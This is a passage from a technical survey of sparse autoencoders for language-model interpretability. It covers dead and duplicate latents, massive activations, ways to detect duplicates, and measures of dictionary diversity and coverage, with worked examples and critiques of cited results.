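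An older remedy for dead latents is resampling, which gives them new weights. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) resamples each dead latent by picking a random input, computing the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and pointing the latent's decoder direction along it. The encoder row gets the same direction at a tenth of the length.

With either method, several revived latents could move toward the same missing feature at once and become near-copies, so a dictionary with few dead latents isn't necessarily varied.

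### Feature starvation

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, from May 2026, traces dead latents to similar directions in the dictionary. Its argument starts from the ideal code for an input, the activations that minimize the L1 loss for a fixed dictionary. This code is very sensitive to the input when two active latents have similar directions. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, the difference between the two directions has a length of only 0.14. If the input moves by 0.1 along that difference, one activation has to rise by 0.71 and the other has to fall by the same amount. If the directions were perpendicular, each activation would only have to change by 0.07.

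A single layer of encoder weights can't easily follow such swings. According to the paper, training then pushes the unstable latents' scores below zero, where they receive no gradient. The paper argues for this last step but doesn't prove it, because its theorems are about the ideal code.

The proposed fix, the adaptive elastic net SAE, adds a squared penalty and gives each latent its own L1 weight:

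$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i z_i + \lambda_2 \|z\|_2^2$$

With the squared penalty, the ideal code moves at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times as far as the input. For the larger model, λ₂ = 0.0001, so this limit is about 35. The pair in the example moves only 10 times as far as the input, so the penalty hardly affects it. The penalty probably matters more when many active directions overlap at once.

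The weights wᵢ are harder to reconcile with the results. According to the paper, they penalize very active latents more, but its formula penalizes them less. A latent with a hundredth of the average activity of the most active 5% gets ten times the base penalty, which should push rarely active latents toward dying. To limit this, training keeps the weights equal for the first 4,000 steps.

| Model | Approximate L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, elastic net |
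|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Pythia-70m | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Pythia-70m | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

The elastic net usually had fewer dead latents than TopK, but its reconstruction was always worse. Neither was trained with an auxiliary loss, which TopK normally uses, so the comparison doesn't show that the elastic net is better than TopK with its usual training.

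The elastic net's effect on duplicates is also mixed. On Pythia-70m at an L0 of 32, a tenth of its latents had a nearest neighbour with a cosine similarity of at least 0.63, compared with 0.33 for TopK. The squared penalty favours duplicate latents, which may explain the increase. On Llama at an L0 of 128, the corresponding similarity was 0.22 for the elastic net and 0.44 for TopK.

The most striking result comes from synthetic data in which 1,024 directions share a large common component. At an L0 of 16, TopK left 97.7% of latents dead and the elastic net left 40.9%. But this data also has a large mean, with a length of about 30, because the sixteen active directions have an average strength of 2 and all point mostly the same way. Inputs vary around the mean by about 3.4, so γ is roughly 9. Simon and colleagues' formulas predict that, at this γ, an uncentred SAE with 1,024 latents starts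 with 95% of them dead under TopK and 32% under ReLU alone. The mean could therefore explain much of the gap between TopK and the elastic net without any instability in the code.

### A cluster of nearly dead latents

In 2023 Neel Nanda replicated Bricken and colleagues' work on a one-layer language model and found that about 60% of the dictionary's latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. These latents formed a separate peak in the histogram of firing rates. Bricken and colleagues had reported that only 7% of their latents were in such a group and another 4% were dead. Nanda had used a simpler form of resampling, which may account for some of the difference.

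The rare latents had almost the same encoder direction. Of these latents, 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's mean, and on one input 95% of them fired together. But their decoder directions were scattered. An SAE trained from a different random seed had a similar cluster, and the two clusters' mean encoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.96. This suggests that the direction reflects something in the language model rather than an accident of initialization. Nanda then trained another SAE with its weights held orthogonal to this direction, but a new cluster formed around a different direction.

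Nanda couldn't work out what the shared direction represented. One suggestion at the time was that these latents were dying. The L1 penalty pushes a useless latent to fire less, and if one encoder direction achieves that best, all such latents would turn toward it. Blocking that direction would send them to the next best. But the rare latents began to fire more often late in training, after about 1.6 billion tokens, which doesn't fit this explanation. The cluster also doesn't always appear. When Nanda trained SAEs on a two-layer model, using a different set of activations, some latents died but few were in this rare group.

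A cluster of collapsed latents can show up as a second peak in the histogram of firing rates. In Nanda's SAE, removing the cluster lowered the reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%. A search for similar decoder directions would have missed this cluster.

### Massive activations

Language models often produce very large activations on a few tokens, typically including the first token of a text. These tokens serve as attention sinks, which attention heads attend to when no other token is more useful. Unlike a constant offset, the large activations remain a problem after centring because they occur on only some inputs.

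*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) examines ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on centred activations from each model's middle layer, usually with five random seeds. They ranked latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they switched each one off. They counted a latent as recurring if another run had a decoder direction similar to its own, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

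In these models, 70–99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Each SAE typically reconstructed this direction from 38 to 106 partly aligned latents, whose components in other directions cancelled out. At most 2.6% of these latents recurred in another run, yet they filled the top of the importance rankings. In the five most affected models, only 5–11% of the 50 most important latents recurred, compared with 47–63% of all latents.

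When latents partly cancel each other, removing one at a time overstates their importance. Suppose two latents point 80 degrees to either side of the first principal component (PC1) and together reconstruct the input's PC1 component exactly. Removing both leaves a squared error equal to the square of that component, but removing only one leaves an error 8.3 times as large, because nothing cancels the part of the remaining latent that is perpendicular to PC1.

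These latents make up only about 1% of live latents, so they waste little width. They mainly take up places among the latents active on a token. On the extreme tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4b and Qwen 2.5 7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents had some alignment with PC1. In Llama 3.1 8B, 62 latents of this kind fired almost exclusively on the first token.

PC1 also inflates the reconstruction score. The SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. A practitioner can check for this by measuring PC1's share of the variance and reporting the error outside PC1 separately. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it well, the overall score understates the fraction of variance missed outside PC1 by a factor of about 1/(1 − w).

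Pan and colleagues tested dropout on Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. At the middle layer of Pythia-160m, the first principal component holds 93.4% of the variance, so a score that doesn't adjust for it would understate the remaining error about fifteenfold. Only 13% of the 50 most important latents for Pythia-160m recurred, compared with 49% of all latents. For Pythia-70m, the two rates were almost equal.

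The simplest response is to leave out the first token. This cut PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen. A more general fix is to subtract the PC1 component before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models where important latents had been less reproducible than the rest, this raised the recurrence of the top 50 latents to 73–99.5%. It also lowered the error outside PC1 by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model. Recurrence across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so the fix doesn't make SAEs reproducible in general. For an already-trained SAE, excluding PC1-aligned latents from the ranking makes the top 50 about as reproducible but leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

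### Experts that learn the same features

Some SAEs contain duplicate latents because they are split into parts that learn the same feature separately. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) split an SAE into smaller ones called experts. A router sends each input to one expert, which saves computation because the others don't run. But the same feature can occur in inputs sent to different experts. If legal and medical texts go to different experts, and both kinds of text can be in French, each of those experts needs its own latent for French.

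Mudide and colleagues trained Switch SAEs on GPT-2 small and measured the share of decoder directions that had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The share was about zero in ordinary TopK SAEs and 5–10% in Switch SAEs of the same width, which also reconstructed slightly worse. Switch SAEs reconstructed better than TopK SAEs when each expert was as wide as the whole TopK SAE, so that both used about the same computation per input.

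*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes Scale SAE, a design meant to reduce this duplication. Its router activates at least two experts, and their latents compete for the same k places. This discourages copies across experts that are active together, but not across experts that never are.

The other change, feature scaling, stretches the differences between encoder rows. It computes the mean row W̄ of each expert and replaces the encoder matrix W with

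$$\hat{W} = \bar{W} + (1 + \omega)(W - \bar{W})$$

where training sets ω, which settled at positive values. Suppose that two rows share a mean of length 1 and differ from it by perpendicular vectors of length 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, and ω = 1 lowers it to 0.2. Exact copies have the same difference from the mean, so they remain copies. An ordinary encoder could also learn the scaled weights directly, which means that any benefit must come from the way scaling changes training.

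Xu and colleagues also used the 0.9 threshold. The share of latents with a neighbour above this threshold was high with one active expert and much lower with two or more. Feature scaling reduced this share further in most settings, by over 50% at an L0 of 16. Some redundancy remained, as when two latents in the same expert both represented Apple the company for the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit.

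In the abstract, Scale SAE is claimed to have 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than existing expert-based SAEs. Both figures appear only there, without the settings behind them. The detailed results show larger improvements in reconstruction, of 37–43% over the next-best baseline at L0 values from 32 to 128. But the SAEs in these comparisons used the same amount of computation, not the same width. Scale SAE had 24,576 latents, while the ordinary TopK and Gated SAEs (Gated SAEs decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly) had only 768, the same as the number of dimensions in GPT-2's activations. The results therefore don't show that Scale SAE would beat an ordinary SAE of the same width.

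Part of the 99% reduction may also reflect a poorly trained Switch baseline. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a Switch SAE with 24,576 latents and 32 experts did not beat the TopK SAE with 768 latents. Mudide and colleagues had trained Switch SAEs of that size on the same layer and dataset, and found them only slightly worse than a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents. Xu and colleagues report that their single-expert runs were unstable.

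## Finding duplicate latents in a trained autoencoder

Reconstruction error and L0 don't reveal how many latents are copies, so researchers look for copies in the trained weights. The usual search compares decoder directions:

1. Run the SAE on a large sample of text and drop the latents that never fire.
2. Divide each decoder direction by its length, and multiply that latent's activations by the same length so that the reconstruction doesn't change.
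3. For each latent, find the other latent whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own.
4. Choose a threshold above which two directions count as copies.
5. Inspect a sample of the pairs above the threshold by comparing the texts on which they fire.
6. Go through the latents in a fixed order and keep each one unless it is too similar to a latent already kept.
7. Report the share of latents that remain, with the threshold, the order and the number of dead latents.

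The share in step 7 depends on whether the denominator includes dead latents. If an SAE has 16,384 latents, of which 1,384 are dead and 12,750 remain after step 6, then 85% of its live latents are distinct, but 78% of the whole dictionary. If some of its duplicate latents died, the first percentage would rise even though the SAE covered nothing new.

Step 1 needs a long sample. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured redundancy in more than 600 SAEs and excluded latents that didn't fire in about 12,000 tokens. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens has an 88% chance of not firing in a sample that short. Almost every latent in these SAEs fired at least once in about 122,000 tokens, so the filter probably removed mostly rare latents. The excluded latents accounted for 39% of the redundant pairs in ReLU SAEs and 52% in JumpReLU SAEs. In a sample of 300,000 tokens,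 a latent that fires once in 100,000 would have a 95% chance of firing at least once.

### Chance similarity and the threshold

Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine similarity that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The largest of n such values lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero, so a random direction's nearest neighbour has a similarity of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}}$$

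Among 16,384 random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small or Pythia-160m, a direction and its nearest neighbor have a cosine similarity of about 0.16, and even the closest of all 134 million pairs would reach only about 0.21. Chance therefore doesn't explain a similarity of 0.9, or even 0.5. The baseline rises if the activations occupy fewer dimensions (in 100 dimensions it would be about 0.4), so a stricter baseline uses random directions with the same covariance as the activations.

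This arithmetic casts doubt on Zhang and Wang's explanation for the pairs their filter removed. They suggest that many dead latents match because their directions are still close to their random starting values. But independent random directions would almost never match at the 0.7 threshold Zhang and Wang used. Something else, such as training before the latents died, must have made their directions similar.

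The chance baseline isn't enough to set the threshold, because related features also have similar directions. Michaud and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour similarities in real SAEs were well above the random level, though few were near 1. A more useful guide is how much reconstruction would be lost by removing a latent. If two directions have similarity c and one latent takes over the other's inputs, it misses 1 − c² of the energy on those inputs. A new latent midway between them does better, missing (1 − c)/2 of their combined energy if the two fired on separate inputs with equal energy.

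| Threshold | Angle | Energy missed if one takes over | Energy missed by a latent midway | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 75% | 25% | Dalili and Mahdavi, to form clusters |
| 0.7 | 46° | 51% | 15% | Zhang and Wang; Leask and colleagues, to match SAEs |
| 0.9 | 26° | 19% | 5% | Mudide and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
| 0.97 | 14° | 6% | 1.5% | Michaud and colleagues |

When two latents have a similarity of 0.7 and one is removed, the other misses half of what the removed one contributed, so many such pairs are related but not duplicates. Reporting the share of duplicates at several similarity thresholds is safer than relying on one.

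The average similarity over all pairs of latents, ignoring signs, is a poor substitute for nearest-neighbour similarity because copies barely affect it. If a tenth of 16,384 latents formed exact pairs, the average would rise by about 0.000006 from a random level of about 0.03. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses this average to look for the right L0. In its toy models, the average is lowest when the SAE's L0 matches the true number of active features, and it rises on either side because latents then mix correlated features. This mixing can also raise nearest-neighbour similarities, so an SAE with a badly chosen L0 may seem to have more copies than it does.

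### The order of removal

How many latents step 6 keeps can depend on which one it starts from. For example, three latents could have directions at 0, 20 and 40 degrees in a plane, with a threshold of 0.9. Adjacent directions have a similarity of 0.94, and the outer two have a similarity of 0.77. If step 6 starts at 0 degrees, it removes only the latent at 20 degrees, and 67% of the dictionary counts as distinct. If it starts at 20 degrees, it removes both of the others, and only 33% does.

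The gap can be much larger in high dimensions. A central direction can have hundreds of neighbours, each tilted 25 degrees away from it in a different perpendicular direction. Each neighbour has a similarity of 0.91 to the centre but only 0.82 to the other neighbours. Starting from the centre leaves one latent, while starting from any neighbour removes only the centre. A general latent surrounded by more specific ones could look like this.

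Sorting the latents from most to least active makes the result repeatable, though it tends to keep general latents and remove specific ones. Comparing results from several random orders shows how much the order matters.

Dalili and Mahdavi used a method that doesn't depend on order. For an SAE on Mistral-7B, they linked every pair of directions with a similarity of at least 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster. At any given threshold, step 6 keeps at least one latent from each group. It may keep many more, because some directions in a group may be connected only through others. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, ten directions spaced 20 degrees apart would form one group even though the first and last are opposite, and step 6 would keep at least four of them.

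For each cluster of more than three latents, they divided the number of latents by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of the cluster's variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 2.18 for GPT-2, where they used a different clustering method. Latents scattered without structure would give a ratio of roughly 1.3 if the analysis subtracts the mean first, so the latents in a cluster seem to share a subspace. The ratio measures a cluster's shape, not how close together its latents are, so it can't distinguish duplicates from latents that tile a subspace.

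Counting pairs exaggerates large clusters, because m mutually similar latents form m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Zhang and Wang counted 1.3 million redundant pairs for ReLU SAEs with 65,536 latents on a small model trained on children's stories. A single cluster of about 1,640 latents would produce that many.

### Direction, firing and effect

Suvorikova and colleagues define three similarities between latents j and k, which have unit directions d and activations h:

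$$s_{dec} = d_j \cdot d_k, \qquad \rho_{act} = \frac{E[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}}, \qquad s_{caus} = \frac{E[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{E\|e_j\|^2\,E\|e_k\|^2}}$$

E is the average over inputs, and e is the change in the model's output after subtracting the latent's contribution from the activation.

Two examples prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely. In the first, every input is a multiple z of a single direction g. Both latents have decoder direction g, but one fires only when z is at most 2 and the other only when z is above 2. Together they reconstruct every input, with a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. In the second, every input is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. Both latents fire at strength z, but one adds g₁ and the other adds g₂, so their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity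 is 1. A plain ReLU latent couldn't produce the first example, because it can't fire at small z and then switch off as z grows. TopK latents can come close, though, if the copies respond to different contexts.

Causal similarity depends on the latents' directions and on when they fire. If the rest of the model is linear, causal similarity equals the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions' effects on the output. Two copies that never fire together therefore have a causal similarity of zero, even if they would change the output in the same way. To detect such copies, an experimenter has to add each direction to the same inputs.

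Latents with similar directions can also have opposite effects. Suppose two directions share a large component and differ only in a small one, which is +0.1 in one latent and −0.1 in the other. Their similarity is 0.98. If the shared component doesn't affect later layers, the two latents have exactly opposite effects on the output.

Decoder similarity is still the usual choice. Leask and colleagues used it because it takes little compute and captures a latent's effect on the reconstruction. Between two of their SAEs on GPT-2 small, decoder similarities above 0.5 tracked activation similarity closely, with an R² of 0.87. This relationship may not hold for copies within one TopK SAE, because they are more likely to fire on different inputs, while matching latents in two separately trained SAEs should fire on the same ones.

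Zhang and Wang argue for comparing decoders rather than encoders, because the encoder determines when a latent fires and the decoder determines what it adds to the reconstruction. They also argue that training already removes latents with duplicate encoders. Two latents with the same encoder row fire together, so a single latent that adds the sum of their directions could replace them and reduce the sparsity penalty. They found that latents with more similar decoders had more similar written explanations. The rank correlation was 0.42 over 95,206 pairs, and it was positive in 130 of 136 SAEs.

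The argument about merging is weaker than it looks, because merging two latents doesn't reduce the L1 penalty if their decoder directions match too. Duplicate encoder directions can also survive training, as Nanda's cluster of rare latents shows, so it's worth repeating step 3 on the encoder rows.

### How similar latents fire

Zhang and Wang compared where the two latents in a pair fire. They used pairs with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 and, as controls, pairs with a similarity below 0.3 that fired about as often. They included only latents that fired at least 20 times.

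| Firing pattern | Definition | Similar pairs | Dissimilar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like duplicates | Each latent fires on at least 80% of the other's tokens | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Nested | One fires on at least 80% of the other's tokens, but the reverse share is at most 60% | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Separate | Each fires on at most 20% of the other's tokens, and at most 10% of all their tokens are shared | 21.5% | 80.0% |
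| Partial overlap | Anything else | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Only about 30% of the similar pairs fire like duplicates. The rest can differ in meaningful ways in when they fire. In one SAE on Pythia-160m, two latents with a similarity of 0.76 respond to different pronouns, one to "they" and the other to "he" and "she". Deduplication with a threshold of 0.7 would delete one of them, while a threshold of 0.9 would keep both.

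Zhang and Wang use the term "feature sharding" for pairs of latents that have similar decoder directions but different encoder rows and fire in separate contexts. In another Pythia-160m SAE, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder similarity is 0.74 and their encoder similarity is 0.21. They fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together.

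The researchers added each direction to the same 18 prompts, all of which called for a noun. Both directions made the word "aim" more likely, raising the model's raw score for it by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61), and the changes were closely correlated across prompts. This suggests that the two latents do a similar job in different contexts. But the researchers picked "aim" after exploring the pair, and measured the effect only on that word.

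For pairs that fire separately, a language model also judged whether the two latents covered distinct subclasses of one category. Its answer was consistently yes for 13% of similar pairs and 3% of matched dissimilar pairs, but more than half of the pairs in each group had too little evidence to judge.

### Matching one latent to several

Duplicate latents also complicate comparisons between two SAEs, such as one trained with dropout and one without. If the first SAE has two copies of a latent and the second has only one, a nearest-neighbour search matches both copies to the same latent. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, so one copy is matched to a less similar latent.

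*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching on SAEs trained with different random seeds. When a latent's nearest neighbour was a better match than its Hungarian partner, the Hungarian method had paired that neighbour with another latent. On Pythia-160m, the average similarity was only slightly higher with nearest neighbours, so requiring one-to-one matches had little overall effect.

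Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, which can match one latent to several. Each latent's weight is its mean squared activation as a fraction of its SAE's total. A transport plan divides each latent's weight among the latents of the other SAE, each of which must receive a total equal to its own weight. In their experiments, each unit of weight moved from latent j to latent k adds 2(1 − ρ_act) to a total. The method picks the plan that minimizes this total plus an entropy term, which spreads the matches out.

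The plan then divides a split latent's weight among the latents it split into. Suppose one SAE has a latent for weekdays, the other has a latent for each day, and Mondays account for 30% of the weekday latent's energy. If we consider only these latents, the plan sends 30% of the weekday latent's weight to the Monday latent. The activation similarity between those two latents is only √0.3 ≈ 0.55, so a search with a threshold of 0.7 would miss this match.

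Absorption works similarly. If a "short" latent absorbs 20% of the energy of a "starts with S" latent, the plan sends 20% of the "starts with S" latent's weight to the "short" latent. This is exact only in the idealized case where no other latents compete and the entropy term vanishes.

In one comparison, two latents from small SAEs both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's weight. The second latent therefore covers almost everything the first does and carries about 1.8 times as much of its SAE's energy, a difference that a single similarity score would not show.

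Optimal transport doesn't find duplicates within one SAE, because it matches each latent to itself. If the transport cost is based on activation similarity, it also treats latents with the same direction as unrelated when they fire in different contexts.

### Weighting latents by activation

If every latent counts equally, a copy that rarely fires matters as much as one that fires constantly. Zhang and Wang therefore rank latents by dominance, which is a latent's share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs:

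$$D_i = E\left[\frac{h_i(x)}{\sum_j h_j(x)}\right]$$

They split each dictionary into quarters by dominance. Even in the most dominant quarter, only 0.2% to 3.8% of latents had a redundant partner, depending on the SAE design, and the other quarters had fewer. The 100 most dominant latents give a very different impression:

| SAE design | Top 100 latents in any redundant pair | Top 100 latents in a redundant pair within the top quarter | Median L0 |
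|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 71.4% | 20.5% | 354 |
| JumpReLU | 29.2% | 14.5% | 682 |
| Gated | 25.6% | 10.9% | 1,383 |
| TopK | 20.9% | 14.5% | 100 |
| BatchTopK | 18.5% | 13.9% | 49 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 2.7% | 50 |

The range from 3.6% to 71.4% is not a reliable ranking of designs, because the SAEs differ widely in L0 and come from different language models. The worst ReLU cases were on the smallest models. Most of the 71.4% for ReLU comes from partners outside the top quarter, which may include latents that hardly fire. Within the top quarter, ReLU is much closer to TopK. ReLU SAEs averaged 296 redundant pairs among their top 100 latents, but a single cluster of 25 mutually redundant latents would produce 300.

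Dominant latents seem to have more near neighbours in general. Zhang and Wang excluded latents that didn't fire in the sample and found that the top quarter of the rest had 1.64 times as many redundant connections as the average latent (median across SAEs). Massive activations could contribute to this, because the latents that reconstruct them fire strongly and share a component. Subtracting the first principal component before training would test this explanation.

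Weighting latents by dominance is better for attribution, where a few strong latents account for much of the explanation. Counting latents equally makes more sense for measuring how much of the dictionary is wasted on copies, because a rare copy takes up as much width as a common one.

### Opposite latents

Step 3 should keep the sign of the cosine similarity. Two latents with opposite directions have a similarity near −1, and a search that ignored the sign would flag them as duplicates. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE often uses two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative along a direction g. One adds 3g when the quantity is 3, and the other adds −3g when it is −3. Removing either latent would lose half of the quantity's range.

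Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many pairs of nearly opposite latents among dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. To compute a latent's antipodality score, they multiplied its encoder similarity by its decoder similarity with every other latent and took the highest product. Opposite latents score near 1 because both similarities are near −1. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Near-identical latents would also score near 1, but the researchers checked for such pairs and found none.

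They also tested whether dense latents are just an artefact of training. They removed the subspace that these latents span from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left, which learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of other latents didn't have this effect.

Some pairs seem to track which of two topics a passage is about. In one text, a pair switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer; in another, the same pair switched between healthcare and a press conference. The researchers steered the model along each direction and asked a language model which latent's example texts the continuation resembled. The answer was unclear in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 71% when they came from other texts.

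Another pair, in a late layer, closely tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing the pair made the model's predictions more certain. Deduplication that ignored signs would delete one latent from each of these pairs and lose half of a signal the model appears to use.

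## Measuring diversity and coverage

A dictionary can pass any test for duplicates and still contain none of the model's features. A set of random directions would pass, for example, because no two of them are very similar. We need other measures to find out how much an SAE has learned, and each of them can be high for reasons other than how much it has learned.

### Latents in use

Utilization is the share of latents that fire at least once in some window of data. It limits how many features a dictionary can detect, because a latent that never fires detects nothing. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured it for 150 SAEs trained on two image generators, counting a latent as used if it fired in the last 256,000 training tokens. One TopK SAE explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its latents. A few directions probably held almost all the variance in the activations it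 was trained on, as they do in language models with massive activations.

To steer image generation with a single latent, such as one that turns a dress red, the researchers needed pictures of what each latent responds to, so they also counted the latents that fired on at least 64 different images. In the same SAE, only 0.5% of the sampled latents did. Centring the activations made 1.8 to 4.4 times as many latents usable in the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs used for steering, and improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons. The TopK SAEs used for steering already had more than 12,000 usable latents without centring, and adding more didn't consistently help.

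Utilization, like the number of dead latents, depends on the window. It also counts each duplicate as a separate latent, so a dictionary made up entirely of duplicate pairs would score 100% if every latent fired.

### Coverage of a reference bank

Coverage compares the dictionary with a list of directions that it ought to contain. It is one of three measures proposed by Pan and colleagues, who report higher values on all three with dropout. For each direction b in a reference bank of m directions, they find the most similar decoder direction d and check whether the similarity exceeds a threshold τ:

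$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos(b_i, d_j) > \tau\right]$$

Adding a latent for a bank direction that the dictionary lacked raises this score, but adding a second copy of a latent doesn't. The score means little unless we know the bank and the threshold, and Pan and colleagues' poster and abstract specify neither. The poster's formula uses the same symbol for the bank as for a decoder matrix, which suggests that the bank came from another SAE. If so, that SAE's faults affect the score. Ten near-copies in the bank would count as ten features, and a dictionary would get no credit for a feature that the other SAE had missed.

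Coverage can depend heavily on the threshold τ. Suppose the bank holds three colours and three shapes as perpendicular directions, and the dictionary has one latent for each of the nine combinations. The "blue square" latent then lies at 45 degrees to both "blue" and "square", a cosine similarity of 0.707. The nine latents cover the whole bank at τ = 0.7, although none of them detects blue things in general, and cover none of it at τ = 0.71. Reporting coverage at several thresholds would show this sensitivity. Removing dead latents first also helps, because their directions stay in the decoder and can still match the bank.

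Coverage can also be measured by comparing latents' firing patterns instead of their directions. *AudioSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs on speech and audio models, takes one latent from each SAE and divides the number of inputs on which both fire by the number on which at least one does. A latent counts as covered if this overlap exceeds a threshold for some latent in the other SAE. The method works even for SAEs trained on different models, whose directions aren't comparable. Absorption also lowers the overlap. If a "starts with S" latent misses a fifth of the words on which a complete one fires, their overlap is at most 0.8, even if their directions match closely.

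Splitting causes the opposite problem. If an SAE has a separate latent for each day of the week, and Monday accounts for 30% of weekday mentions, the Monday latent has an overlap of 0.3 with a general weekday latent. At a threshold of 0.5, the weekday latent may count as uncovered, even though the separate latents together fire on the same words.

### Semantic volume and effective rank

Pan and colleagues' other two measures don't need a bank. Semantic volume starts from the latents' written explanations. A text model turns each explanation into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. With the embeddings as the columns of a matrix V,

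$$\text{Semantic volume} = \log\det(V^\top V + \varepsilon I)$$

The determinant of VᵀV is the squared volume of the box that the embeddings span. It is largest when the embeddings are perpendicular and zero when one is a linear combination of the others. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite when the determinant is zero.

Effective rank uses a matrix's singular values, which describe how far the matrix extends along each of its main axes. After dividing them by their sum to get shares p, it takes the exponential of their entropy:

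$$\text{Effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The effective rank is the number of equally strong axes that would have the same entropy. Four perpendicular unit vectors have four singular values of 1, so each value's share of their sum is 0.25 and the effective rank is 4. If the fourth vector becomes a copy of the first, the singular values are 1.41, 1, 1 and 0. The shares are then 0.41, 0.29, 0.29 and 0, and the effective rank is 2.96.

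For semantic volume, the same change turns the eigenvalues of VᵀV from 1, 1, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 1, 0. The zero eigenvalue adds ln ε to the total, and ln ε is −6.9 at ε = 0.001 and −13.8 at ε = 0.000001.

| Four unit vectors | Effective rank | Semantic volume, ε = 0.001 | Semantic volume, ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All perpendicular | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two at a cosine similarity of 0.9, the rest perpendicular | 3.62 | −1.65 | −1.66 |
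| Two identical, the rest perpendicular | 2.96 | −6.21 | −13.12 |

The choice of ε has little effect on the penalty for the near-copies, but it determines most of the penalty for an exact copy. A gap of 30 in semantic volume could therefore come from about five repeated explanations at the larger ε, or little more than two at the smaller one. Semantic volume also depends on the number of explanations. With 1,000 explanations and 768-dimensional embeddings, at least 232 eigenvalues are zero before adding ε. At ε = 0.001, these contribute about −1,600, however varied the explanations are.

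Effective rank has a related weakness when applied to decoder directions. It can't exceed the number of dimensions, so a wide dictionary could lose half its distinct directions with almost no change in the score. For example, in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m, 16,384 random directions would have an effective rank of about 510, and replacing half of them with exact copies of the other half would lower it only to about 508.

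Pan and colleagues' poster doesn't specify the embedding model, the value of ε, the number of explanations or the matrix used to compute effective rank. In its plots, effective rank ranges from roughly 78 to 84 and semantic volume from roughly −100 to −70. A hundred embeddings with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.6 would have an effective rank of 84 and a semantic volume of −87, so the two measures may describe a sample of about 100 explanations rather than the whole dictionary. In that case, they also depend on the model that wrote the explanations, since vague explanations make different latents look alike.

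Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, use the name "effective rank" for a different measure. They compute it from the eigenvalues of the latents' co-activation matrix, which records how strongly each pair fires together, whereas Pan and colleagues use singular values. This version measures how varied the firing is and ignores the decoder. For example, if four latents fire equally often, equally strongly and never together, their effective rank is 4, even if two of them have identical decoder directions. If two of the four always fire together instead, it drops to 2.83, even if their directions are perpendicular.

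### Benchmarks with known features

None of these measures can establish that the latents correspond to real features, because nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. Synthetic data solves this problem because researchers choose the features themselves. In *SynthSAEBench*, released in February 2026, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso define 16,384 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. To make an activation, they choose which features are present, give each a strength and add up the scaled directions. Each activation contains 34 features on average.

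The data imitates several properties of language models. Some features are far more common than others. Two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can occur only when "dog" does. Features at the same level under one parent never occur together. The typical length of an activation vector matches that in a layer of Pythia-160m. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real SAEs always have fewer latents than the model has features.

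Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use these scores to measure recovery:

| Score | How it works | Value for a random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
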